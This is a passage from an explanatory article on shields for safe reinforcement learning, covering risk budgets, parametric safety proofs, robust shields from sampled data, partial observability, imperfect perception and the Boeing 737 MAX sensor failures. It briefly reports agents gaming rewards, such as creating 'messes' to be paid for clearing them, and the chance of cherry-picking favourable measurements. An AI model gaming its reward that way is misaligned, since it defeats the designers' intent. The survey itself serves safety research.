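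Heck and colleagues measured how many choices each shield allowed, not how much reward the agents earned. Their agents had also finished training, whereas an agent that is still learning keeps changing the probabilities of its choices. The histories in the log include those probabilities, so old entries may no longer match what the agent does, and the shield may need to relearn much of what it had accepted.

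The new shields take more computing, but not a prohibitive amount. The zero-risk shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 choices a second, including the simulation itself, and the online shield handled 700 to 1,800. The online shield used up to 432 megabytes of memory, whereas the simple shields needed less than 15. Longer episodes slow the online shield. On the small drone grid, it handled 2,200 choices a second with 10-step episodes and 300 with 200-step episodes, which is still under 4 milliseconds per choice. The offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps of data in most cases, though not for the greedy drone on the small grid.

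### Declaring the risk in advance

The impossibility theorem assumes that the shield doesn't know what the agent would do on other branches. Another group of researchers removes this assumption by having the agent declare what it would do. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall) develops such a shield for MDPs whose safety-relevant probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), covered in the next section, extends the approach to probabilities known only within a range.

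In their method, the agent carries a risk budget y, which starts at the limit for the whole run. At each step it chooses an action and also states how much budget it will have in each state that could come next. The shield accepts the proposal if

Σ Pr(next state) × budget for that state ≤ y

and if no state receives a budget smaller than the lowest risk achievable from there.

In the example with two sides, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. To follow the left-risk policy, it assigns 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. If it happens to go left, its budget of 1 allows the harmful action, while on the right its budget of 0 allows only the harmless one. The right-risk policy swaps the two budgets. The reckless policy would need a budget of 1 on both sides, so the shield blocks it at the start.

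Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules is safe. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the agent can do as well under the shield as any safe policy, apart from a small loss if the computed risks are only approximate. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the shields that Heck and colleagues studied receive no such declaration.

The drawback is that the agent has to cooperate by learning to divide its budget as well as to act, which an agent behind an ordinary post-shield doesn't have to do. A poor division doesn't make the agent unsafe, but it may leave budget on branches where it is useless. The budgets can take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the learning problem larger. The researchers used a rule of thumb to help choose them in their experiments.

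*ProSh* (2025) applies a risk budget to agents that learn without a model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the "backup critic", which the system has to learn, and its theory mainly covers environments without chance events. The researchers suggest adding a safety margin that adapts as the critic becomes more accurate, so that the agent is also safe early in training.

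## When the environment's behaviour is only partly known

Suppose a learning agent drives a car towards an obstacle d metres ahead. Every T seconds it chooses either to accelerate at rate A or to brake at rate B, and it can't change its choice in between. A shield has to determine when accelerating is safe. Because speed and distance vary continuously, it needs a formula rather than a table of states like the one the water tank's shield used.

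If the agent accelerates, it must still be able to stop afterwards. Starting at speed v, the car covers vT + AT²/2 metres during the interval and reaches a speed of v + AT. A car that brakes at rate B from speed w stops after w²/(2B) metres. Accelerating is therefore safe if

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the same condition for a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. They write the train's controller and equations of motion in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Engineers can prove the train safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic.

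The proof rests on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true through every cycle. For the car, the invariant is that it can still stop in time, or v²/(2B) ≤ d:

- If the invariant holds, d can't be negative, so the car hasn't hit the obstacle.
- Braking preserves the invariant, because every metre the car travels while braking also shortens its remaining stopping distance by a metre.
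- Accelerating preserves it because the shield allows acceleration only when the car could still stop after a full interval. If the interval ends early, the car needs even less room.

The argument covers any number of cycles and any learning algorithm. But it depends on the value of B. For a car at 20 metres per second, with an acceleration of 2 and a reaction interval of 0.1 seconds, the condition gives these distances:

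| | Braking rate 5 | Braking rate 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while accelerating | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Stopping distance from 20.2 m/s | 40.8 m | 51.0 m |
| Distance needed to accelerate safely | 42.8 m | 53.0 m |

Suppose the designers assume a braking rate of 5, but the road is wet and the real rate is 4. At 42.8 metres from the obstacle, the shield still lets the car accelerate. The car then brakes as hard as it can and hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. The proof contains no error, but it holds only if the car can brake at the assumed rate.

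The designers could assume very weak brakes to be safe. With a braking rate of 3, the car would need to be 70 metres away before accelerating, even on a dry road where 43 metres would be enough. Alternatively, they could start with limited knowledge and use what the agent observes.

### Checking the model while the agent acts

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) proposed justified speculative control, a method that applies a proof only while observations agree with the proof's model. The method uses two tests, which a tool called ModelPlex derives from the verified model. The controller monitor checks whether the verified controller could take a proposed action in the current state. For the car, it evaluates the condition for safe acceleration. The model monitor checks whether the latest change of state is consistent with the model.

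At each step, the model monitor compares the previous state, the action and the new state. If they fit the model, the agent must choose an action that the controller monitor accepts; if they don't, it may choose any action. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared should slow to 19.5 metres per second after a tenth of a second, so a reading of 19.6 contradicts the model and lifts the restriction.

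Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe as long as every observed change fits the model, both while it learns and when it uses the finished policy. Once a change doesn't fit, justified speculative control lifts the restriction, because a proof about the wrong model gives no reason to believe that the actions it permits are safe or that the others are dangerous. The water tank's shield also allows every action once the tank does something its abstraction rules out, but it never restricts actions again, whereas justified speculative control checks the model again at every step.

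Fulton and Platzer turned the monitors' yes-or-no tests into a number and used it as a reward to guide an agent whose model has failed. The reward draws the agent back towards situations that the model describes. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, this reduced the number of unsafe states the agent reached. Agents also found safe policies faster when the model was right. Fulton and Platzer call these experiments preliminary and offer no guarantee after the model has failed.

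The method would not save the car with weak brakes. The car accelerates exactly as the model predicts, so the monitor detects no error. The car's motion first contradicts the model when it brakes, and by then it needs 51 metres to stop and has less than 41. The monitor also checks only the latest change. If the agent next accelerates for a tenth of a second, the motion fits the model again and the faulty limit is restored.

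Measurement errors cause a further difficulty. Fulton and Platzer assume that the agent observes the whole state, and the monitor in their example requires speed and position to match the equations exactly. With a real speedometer, this monitor would raise constant false alarms unless it tolerated some error, and that tolerance might make it miss a small fault in the brakes.

According to Feng and colleagues, a later extension starts with a finite list of plausible models and discards those that observations contradict. A car with braking rates of 4 and 5 on its list could keep to the 53-metre limit until it had ruled out a rate of 4. This avoids the late discovery, provided the list includes the true rate.

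### Proofs with unknown parameters

Feng and colleagues use a range of possible values instead of a list. They leave the unknown quantity in the proof as a symbol and let the shield fill in a bound on it from data. For the car, the condition would use b, a lower bound on the true braking rate:

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) ≤ d

The proof holds for any valid lower bound b, so engineers need to do it only once. They must also show that better information never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. That is true here because a higher b only shortens the stopping distance.

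The shield has to calculate b from noisy measurements. Suppose each measurement of the braking rate has a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. From the average of n measurements, the shield can set

b = average − zσ/√n

where z depends on the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. For a probability of one in a million, z is about 4.75. If the true rate is 5 and the measurements average 5, the car's limits change as follows:

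| Information about the brakes | Bound b | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| initial assumption | 3 | 70.0 m |
| 25 measurements | 4.52 | 47.1 m |
| 100 measurements | 4.76 | 44.9 m |
| exact knowledge | 5 | 42.8 m |

On the wet road, 100 measurements would average about 4, and the shield would require 56 metres. The car never overestimates its brakes, because it starts from a cautious assumption and relaxes it only as far as the data justify.

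Every new bound has some probability of being wrong, and these probabilities add up. The designers therefore set a safety budget ε for the whole run, and each update uses part of it. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating and keeps its current bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe throughout a run of any length with probability at least 1 − ε.

The agent can decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must do so without knowing their values. Otherwise it could measure the brakes many times and keep only the most favourable results, which the researchers compare to p-hacking. The shield also can't reuse a measurement in a later cycle. The results of one cycle influence where the agent goes next, so reusing them would allow the agent to cherry-pick indirectly.

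The unknown quantity can also vary from place to place. In one task, a train runs on a track whose slope nobody has measured. The designers state the largest and smallest effect the slope can have on the train's acceleration, and how quickly this effect can change per metre. The shield uses the largest effect until it has measurements. A measurement at one point then bounds the effect at nearby points, but the bound gets weaker with distance. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise but includes more distant ones, so the best set to average depends on the track and the sensors. The agent can learn which measurements to average by trial and error, because every choice it is allowed to make produces a valid bound.

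Feng and colleagues compared an agent without a shield, one with a fixed shield that used only the initial bounds, and one with an adaptive shield. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Simulated task | Crashes in training without shield | Return without shield | Return with fixed shield | Return with adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
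| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on smooth tracks, noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No agent with a shield crashed in training or testing. The unshielded aircraft still averaged 25 crashes during the 10,000 test steps. In every task, the adaptive shield recovered at least half of the return lost under the fixed shield, and in the last two it recovered nearly all of it. In the aircraft task, the other pilot might not be following the same collision-avoidance rules. The shield treats the other aircraft as hostile until it has enough evidence that the aircraft is cooperating, after which the agent can use gentler manoeuvres.

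The budget was one in 1,000 for all training on the hill and one in ten million per episode elsewhere, which also adds up to one in 1,000 over 10,000 episodes. The absence of crashes therefore matches the theorem's prediction, but a few simulation runs could not confirm probabilities this small.

The four case studies required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X completed 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and the researchers estimate that an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour. The shields added no more than 15 per cent to the training time, since most of the work takes place before training.

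The guarantee still depends on the equations, the initial bounds and the description of the sensor noise. Suppose the brake sensor always reads 0.5 too high. With 100 measurements, the formula subtracts only 0.24, so the bound would almost certainly exceed the true braking rate. More data would make this worse by shrinking the margin around a wrong average.

### Robust shields for unknown probabilities

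The car's brakes follow an equation with one unknown number. In the tasks that probabilistic shields handle, such as flying a drone in gusty wind, the unknowns are the probabilities of each action's outcomes. The shields in the previous section require these probabilities to be known. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each known set of probabilities with a range of possible sets, which gives a model called a robust MDP.

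They treat the robust MDP as a game. The agent chooses an action, and an adversary chooses the probabilities of the next states from within the permitted range. A policy counts as safe only if it keeps the probability of harm within the limit whatever the adversary chooses. Like the water tank's opponent, the adversary is a mathematical device for covering the worst case, but it can choose only the probabilities, not the next state itself.

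The shield first needs the lowest worst-case risk that the agent can achieve from each state:

β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise the minimum over actions of the maximum over permitted probabilities of the expected β of the next state

A computer finds these values by applying the formula repeatedly. The agent then divides a risk budget y among the possible next states, as in the earlier method from some of the same researchers. No state's budget may be below its β, and the shield checks that

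the maximum over permitted probabilities of Σ Pr(next state) × budget for that state ≤ y

The only change from the earlier rule is the maximum. The agent can also propose a random choice between actions, and the shield then averages their worst cases.

### From a thousand samples to a guarantee

The permitted ranges come from data. Suppose a drone tries to fly through a gap between two buildings 1,000 times in a simulator, and the wind pushes it into a wall 50 times. The estimated crash probability is 5 per cent, but the true value could be higher. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate such ranges, includes every probability for which 50 crashes would not be surprisingly many or few. At 95 per cent confidence, the range is 3.7 to 6.5 per cent.

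Suppose the drone's probability of crashing must not exceed 6 per cent. A shield that relied on the estimate of 5 per cent would let the drone through the gap. The robust shield has to allow for 6.5 per cent, so it rejects a policy that always takes the gap. It would accept a policy that takes the gap about 92 per cent of the time and takes a risk-free detour otherwise, because 0.92 × 6.5 is just under 6. With 10,000 samples and the same share of crashes, the range would lie within half a percentage point of 5 per cent, so the drone could always take the gap.

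A real model has many unknown probabilities, and the guarantee requires all their ranges to be right. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the permitted error equally among the ranges. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent with 1,000 unknown probabilities, each range can have only a 0.005 per cent chance of being wrong. The range for the gap then widens to roughly 3 to 8 per cent.

The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The ranges estimated from the sample contain the true probabilities with 95 per cent confidence, and if they do, each flight has at most a 6 per cent chance of causing harm. If the sample was unrepresentative, the shield may be too permissive on every flight, and the operator cannot tell this from the calculation.

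Another problem is that no amount of data can prove that an event is impossible. If the wind never pushed the drone into a wall in 1,000 attempts, the true probability could still be as high as 0.37 per cent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designers know either which transitions can happen or a minimum probability that every possible transition has. If that minimum is 1 per cent, 1,000 attempts that all end in the same state are enough to rule out any other state.

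### What the robust shields achieved

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested four versions of the shield. One used the exact probabilities, one used simple estimates, and two were robust. One robust shield was given the possible transitions in advance, and the other was given only a minimum transition probability. Both had an overall confidence of 95 per cent. The learned shields used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state.

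The six tasks came in pairs. In the first pair, the agent had to keep a media buffer from running empty without overusing a fast connection. In the second, it crossed a grid with bombs, and in one version it had to reach a medic within ten steps of touching a bomb. The third pair was two versions of *Pac-Man*, one with slippery controls.

The robust shields met the safety limit wherever the researchers could build them. With few or moderately many samples, the shield with simple estimates often broke the limit, although its agents often earned high rewards. With small samples, the robust shields were very cautious and their agents earned less. In slippery *Pac-Man*, the ranges from the smallest samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. As the samples grew, the results approached those of the shield with exact probabilities.

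The comparison shows that ignoring sampling error can make a shield unsafe, but it is a weak test of strict limits. Four of the six tasks allowed a violation in up to half of all runs. The strictest allowed 1 per cent, but the researchers measured safety on only 45 episodes, 15 for each of three training runs. Even if none of those episodes had a violation, the true rate could still be about 6 per cent, so the evidence for safety under strict limits comes from the proof rather than the experiment.

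Like the earlier shield for *Pac-Man*, the robust one ignores the items that the player collects. These can be present or absent in up to 2²⁸ combinations, and leaving them out reduces the model to 4,624 states. The proof that the agent stays safe still holds for the full game. The proof that the agent loses little reward by using the shield also requires the assumption that the history of these simplified states determines the full history.

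### Two meanings of "shield"

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that their shield admits every safe policy of the robust MDP and no unsafe one. A month earlier, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* had proved that no shield can always do both. The two results look contradictory, especially since an MDP with known probabilities is just a robust MDP whose ranges have shrunk to single values. They are compatible because they define a shield differently:

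| | Impossibility theorem | Robust shielding |
|---|---|---|
| What the shield receives | the history and the proposed choice of action | the current state, its own memory, the proposed choice of action and a budget for each next state |
| What its memory contains | the past states, actions and choices | the progress towards a violation and the remaining budget |
| When it admits a policy | it leaves every choice unchanged | some assignment of budgets makes every choice acceptable |

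In the theorem's example with two sides and a limit of 50 per cent, an agent on the left that proposes the harmful action may be following a safe policy or the reckless one. The theorem's shield can't distinguish the two, but the robust shield can check the budget that the agent declared for the left.

The phrase "some assignment" means that a safe policy passes the robust shield only with suitable budgets, which someone has to supply. If the shield or a fixed rule chooses the budgets from the history and the proposed action, the system becomes a shield in the theorem's sense, so the impossibility result applies again.

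This happens in the researchers' own software. For simplicity, it adds the same margin to the β of every possible next state, up to a maximum of 1, instead of letting the agent choose the budgets freely. In the example, each side gets a budget of 0.5. An agent that always takes the harmful action on the left and never on the right is safe, but the software would block it because a budget of 0.5 permits the harmful action at most half the time. The software remains safe, but unlike the full method, it doesn't admit every safe policy.

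The claim also concerns policies that are safe for every probability in the learned ranges. When the ranges are wide, many policies that would be safe in the real environment do not meet this condition. The robust shield built from few samples can therefore be optimal for its model but much stricter than the real environment requires.

### Gathering the first samples

A shield computed from data can't protect the agent that collects the data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a simulator or earlier records already exist. In their experiments, they sampled every action in every state. The grid with bombs has 225 cells and five actions, so 20,000 samples of each combination amount to 22.5 million moves, many of them next to a bomb. This does no harm in a simulator, but sampling with a real drone would mean flying it at walls thousands of times.

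A simulator is also a model. If it produces gusts less often than they occur in reality, the ranges will be narrow and wrong, and the stated confidence will apply only to the simulator. Records from real flights avoid this error, but they cover only what earlier pilots or programs did. An untried action could have any result, so the shield must allow for the possibility that it always causes harm.

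In principle, the agent could try such an action rarely enough to stay within its limit. If the limit is 1 per cent and everything else is free of risk, it could take the untried action in one run out of a hundred. Collecting 1,000 samples would then require about 100,000 runs. If the action always caused harm, about 1,000 of those runs would end in harm, even though the agent had stayed within its limit. An operator would presumably stop the trials much sooner, but only after at least one had caused harm.

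The method of Feng and colleagues lets the agent collect its first data safely in the real environment because it starts from a bound known to be true. The car keeps its distance on the assumption that its brakes are weak, and each time it brakes it learns how strong they are. The robot in the night-time task, by contrast, has to search for the information it needs. It must cross a river by a bridge whose position it doesn't know, and it can detect the bridge only from nearby with its lamp on. It learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge, while the shield kept it out of the water.

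Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, tried to shield an agent without a prior model of its environment. Their system records sequences of actions and results as a branching tree and merges branches that look similar enough. It treats the merged tree as an approximate model of the environment and repeatedly computes a new shield from it, using the same method as for the water tank. Merging lets the shield block some actions the agent hasn't tried, because they resemble actions that led to harm elsewhere.

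The shield treats an action as safe if there is no evidence about its result, because otherwise it would forbid everything at the start and the agent could never learn. So the first violations are unavoidable unless the agent is lucky. Waga and colleagues prove only that the shield becomes safe in the limit, after the agent has explored every action the shield allows in sufficiently long episodes. They also assume that the same actions by the agent and its surroundings always have the same result.

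In seven simulated tasks, with 30 training runs each, this shield led to fewer episodes with violations than either no shield or an earlier method for unknown environments. On a racing track, it reduced them by about 77 per cent compared with no shield. On a grid where two robots had to avoid each other, the reduction was smaller, from 6,996 episodes to 5,623. The finished policies on that grid avoided violations in 73 per cent of test episodes, compared with 80 per cent without the shield. The researchers suggest that the shield blocked useful exploration by treating harmless actions as similar to harmful ones.

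The four methods need different knowledge in advance and offer different protection at the start:

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | Source of the first data | Protection during the first steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified speculative control | complete equations with correct values | none needed for the proof | full, while observations fit the model |
| Parametric safety proofs | the form of the equations, true initial bounds and the distribution of sensor noise | cautious actions in the real environment | safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε |
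| Robust shielding | the states that matter for safety, and either the possible transitions or their minimum probability | a simulator or existing records | none during sampling |
| Dynamic shielding | what counts as a violation | unrestricted trial and error | none for actions without evidence |

An agent can be safe from its first step only if someone already knows at least one safe action for every situation it may reach. That knowledge can be crude, such as a very low estimate of how strong the brakes are, but data can't replace it, because the agent would have to act to collect the data.

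All four methods also need a usable description of the current state. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies this as a major drawback of learning with formal guarantees, because most such methods work only with symbols defined by hand. Checking the condition for safe acceleration requires numerical values for the speed and the distance to the obstacle, but a car's camera supplies only pixels. In two of the tasks Waga and colleagues used, the agent learned from images, but the shield received a simplified set of discrete observations.

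## When the agent cannot see the whole state

A shield works out safe actions from the current state, but an agent often has sensor readings for only part of that state. Two situations that look the same to the agent may then call for different actions. Suppose a robot has a map of this grid but doesn't know exactly where it is:

```
        1      2      3      4
   a    .      .      .      exit
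   b    .      trap   .      .
```

The robot starts in a1 or a2. Its only sensor detects whether the current cell is a trap, the exit or neither, and gives the same reading in both starting cells. Moving down is safe from a1 but leads into the trap from a2.

A shield can handle this by tracking both cells and allowing only actions that are safe in each. It blocks the move down but allows a move to the left, because a robot that drives into a wall stays where it is. After that move the robot must be in a1, so the shield can allow it to go down. If the robot moves right instead, it ends up in a2 or a3, and the shield still blocks the move down.

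### Shields over sets of states

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends an MDP with a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives the observation but not the state, so it has to base its decisions on the history of its actions and observations.

An agent that knows all the probabilities can calculate a belief, which gives the probability that it is in each state. A simpler record contains only the states with a probability above zero. After every action and observation, the shield updates this set:

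new set = {s′ : the action can lead to s′ from some state in the old set, and s′ can produce the observation}

As with the water tank, the shield needs a winning region, but each position in the game is now a set of states. The shield allows an action only if every set that could follow is also winning. Checking the states one by one would not be enough, because if the agent cannot tell whether an aircraft is too far left or too far right on a taxiway, for example, there may be a safe action for each case but none that is safe for both. The shield has to keep the agent from reaching such a set.

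In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combined shields of this kind with deep reinforcement learning. Their shields need a list of the possible transitions but not the probabilities of those transitions. If the only rule is to avoid harm, the list can include some transitions that never happen, as the water tank's abstraction does. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the list has to be exact, because otherwise the only route to the goal might depend on a listed transition that never happens.

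### With a shield, without one, and after its removal

Carr and colleagues used six grid environments with between 37 and 5,976 states. In one, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery had to reach the far corner without running out of power. In another, a robot that could see only a short distance had to escape a faster one. Computing each shield took less than three minutes. The researchers trained agents with five algorithms, including PPO and deep Q-learning. In some runs, they switched the shield off or began to phase it out after the first 1,000 episodes.

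They published violation counts for one of the algorithms, REINFORCE. These are averages across the six environments over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

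Without a shield, the agent broke the rules in 63 per cent of training episodes. Removing the shield suddenly caused many violations because the agent had come to depend on it. To remove it gradually, the researchers applied the shield with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent received some penalties while still partly protected. The agent learned to imitate the shield well but still committed five violations. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is overly strict and a violation would be unfortunate rather than critical.

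Some agents received the set of possible states but no shield. They usually learned faster than agents with only the raw observations, but still acted unsafely. The set summarises the past and doesn't predict what an action will do, so the agent has to try a harmful action to learn that it is harmful. In *Obstacle*, a maze of traps much like the grid above, one such agent moved south because that was the best choice in most of the cells it might have been in. It moved south again and hit a trap. Even an agent that received the shield's list of safe actions as advice did far worse than one that had to obey the shield.

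The shield also helped agents find rewards. In *Obstacle*, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, while one choosing at random among the shield's permitted actions reached the exit after about 47. The benefit was small in the escape task, where the shield seldom had to restrict the agent. In the rover task, the agent without a shield did better when episodes were very short, as it risked running out of power and often reached its goal in time.

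### What a computer can and cannot work out

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states. The smallest maze has 37 states and therefore about 137 billion such sets, although most of them never arise. Deciding whether an agent can reach a goal with probability 1 and avoid harm with certainty is EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm can always find the answer in exponential time, but no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time.

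Questions about exact probabilities or rewards can be harder still. A POMDP has infinitely many possible beliefs, and finding the policy with the highest expected reward over unlimited time is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, even with a complete model.

Conservative approximations avoid some of this work by replacing the exact calculation with a simpler, more cautious one. A shield may track a larger set of possible states than necessary if the larger set is easier to describe. Any action that is safe throughout the larger set is also safe throughout the smaller one. However, the shield also blocks actions that are unsafe only in states the agent can't be in.

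*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a large problem into parts, each with its own shield. A maze might have one small shield for each quarter, covering that quarter's cells and those just across the border. The agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it.

| Environment | States in full model | Time for one shield | States per part | Time for all parts |
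|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Obstacle*, size 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| *Obstacle*, size 20 | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| *Intercept*, size 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| *Intercept*, size 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The small shields have to be conservative at the borders. If the agent never starts in a given quarter, that quarter's shield has to account for every way the agent might enter, including some that never occur. The researchers prove that no permitted action leads to a forbidden state, but the proof doesn't ensure that there is always an action all the small shields permit.

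### When a label is wrong

The robot in the grid knows that a1 and a2 look alike, so its shield can account for both. A grounding error is more dangerous because it can remove the true state from the set of possible states. Suppose the robot's camera reads numbers painted on the cells and misreads the 2 in a2 as a 1. If the model assumes the camera is always right, the set shrinks to {a1}, the shield allows the move down, and the robot enters the trap.

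The shield cannot detect the mistake from its input, as with the drone whose contact switch closed at 30 metres. The hand-coded software that located the character in *Montezuma's Revenge* could have caused the same problem.

If the designers add misreadings to the model, the camera can read a 1 in either cell, so that reading no longer rules out a2 and the set remains {a1, a2}. A shield that records only what is possible therefore gains nothing from the camera, even if the camera misreads one number in a million. To use an imperfect camera, the shield needs the camera's error rate.

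*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates these error rates from labelled examples, using the Clopper–Pearson ranges described in the previous section. Because the error rates are uncertain, its shield keeps a range of beliefs instead of one. It allows an action only if the probability that the action is safe is at least β under every belief in the range.

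They illustrate the update with two states, which could stand for a path that is clear and a path that is blocked. Suppose the shield starts with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6 that the path is clear. The camera then reports "clear", which it does 70 to 90 per cent of the time when the path is clear and 20 to 40 per cent of the time when it is blocked. Bayes' rule gives the lowest and highest probabilities that the path really is clear:

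lowest = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

highest = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87

The shield lets the robot go ahead when β is 0.5 but not when it is 0.6. Calculating the exact range over many steps quickly becomes impractical, so the method makes another conservative approximation, enclosing that range in a larger, simpler one.

The researchers compared several shields on *TaxiNet*, in which an aircraft estimates its position on a taxiway from camera images, and on a version of *Obstacle* with 50 states and three observations. A run is "stuck" if the shield blocks every action. The table gives results from 200 runs, using the settings that produced the fewest failures for each of the two belief-based shields.

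| Shield | *TaxiNet*: failed / stuck | *Obstacle*: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Set of possible states | almost all stuck at the start | about 1–2% / 98–99% |
| Single belief | 35.5% / 15.5% | 16% / 52% |
| Range of beliefs | 25.5% / 21.5% | 6% / 80% |

The set-based shield had no winning region for *TaxiNet*, because its sets contained states that needed conflicting actions. The shield that tracked a range of beliefs prevented more failures than the one that tracked a single belief, but only 14 per cent of its runs in *Obstacle* finished safely, compared with 32 per cent for the single-belief shield. It was also at least a hundred times slower, and impractical for the two larger test problems. In one of these, balancing a pole on a cart, the observations almost identified the state, and all the shields that could run did about equally well.

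The theorem gives only a weak guarantee. If the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, and actions that are safe in the true state never lead to harm, a run of H steps stays safe with probability at least β^H. For β = 0.95 and 20 steps, this bound is only 36 per cent. In tests at this setting, 66 to 73 per cent of the *TaxiNet* runs avoided failure. Guaranteeing 99 per cent safety over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.9995, and a shield that strict would probably block almost every action when the camera is this unreliable.

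An earlier method, from *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), uses the camera's neural network to produce a set of possible states instead of a single guess. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. The researchers tested it with 5,500 images from a simulated wheeled robot on a taxiway. At 95 per cent confidence, the robot completed more runs than with a shield that used only the network's best guess. Higher confidence led to fewer failures, but the sets grew so large that the robot usually got stuck.

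The chosen probability applies only if the robot's images come from the same distribution as those used to calibrate the network. A shield changes where the robot goes and therefore which images it receives. Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new images with the shield on and recalibrating the network, but they leave the proof of safety under imperfect perception to future work.

### Learning safely from images

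*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learns from images while a proved safety rule checks its actions. Before training, the researchers teach an object detector to find the objects that matter for safety. They need only one picture of each object, which they paste onto a background in many positions. During training, the detector supplies the objects' positions to the safety rule, and the system replaces any unsafe action with a random safe one. The learner still receives the whole image, so nobody has to define symbols for things that affect only the reward.

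The table shows medians over at least four training runs:

| Simulated task | Unsafe actions, PPO alone | Unsafe actions, PPO with safety rule | Final reward, PPO alone | Final reward, PPO with safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting X's and avoiding O's | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
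| Clearing up "messes" among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes, and the agent earns a reward for clearing them up. The safety rule stopped the agent from creating messes to earn this reward.

The proof assumes that the detector places every relevant object within a known distance ε of its true position. It also assumes a known maximum number of objects, a correct model of how they move, and at least one safe action in every state the agent reaches. The safety rule adds a margin to cover the detector's error. In the braking example from the previous section, a car that needed 42.8 metres to accelerate safely would need a measured distance of 43.8 metres if the detector could be off by one metre.

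Such a margin doesn't help if the detector misses an object or labels a pedestrian as a shadow. The researchers call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. That is plausible for their test images, which are simple drawings of familiar objects, but much less plausible for a camera on a busy street at night. They acknowledge that absolute safety with untrusted perception is "epistemologically challenging", and suggest making the detector more robust to deliberately misleading images.

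### An override with a faulty sensor

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved the same kind of error in a system without machine learning. The aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Java, killing all 189 people on board. According to AIN (2019), Indonesia's official investigation found that MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, also followed faulty data from a single sensor.

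The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue in the summary of its review. The next two are MCAS's repeated commands after resetting and the extent of its authority over the aircraft's trim. A filter that can override an agent raises similar design questions about whether it has an independent check on its readings, how often it can intervene, and how much it can change the agent's actions.

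The pilots were supposed to be the last safeguard, but US accident investigators at the NTSB found that crews facing several alarms at once did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a robot whose shield has blocked every action could alert a human operator. The system's safety would then depend on how quickly and accurately the operator responds, which the shield's proof doesn't cover.

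## Goals with no deadline: what blocking and learning cannot secure

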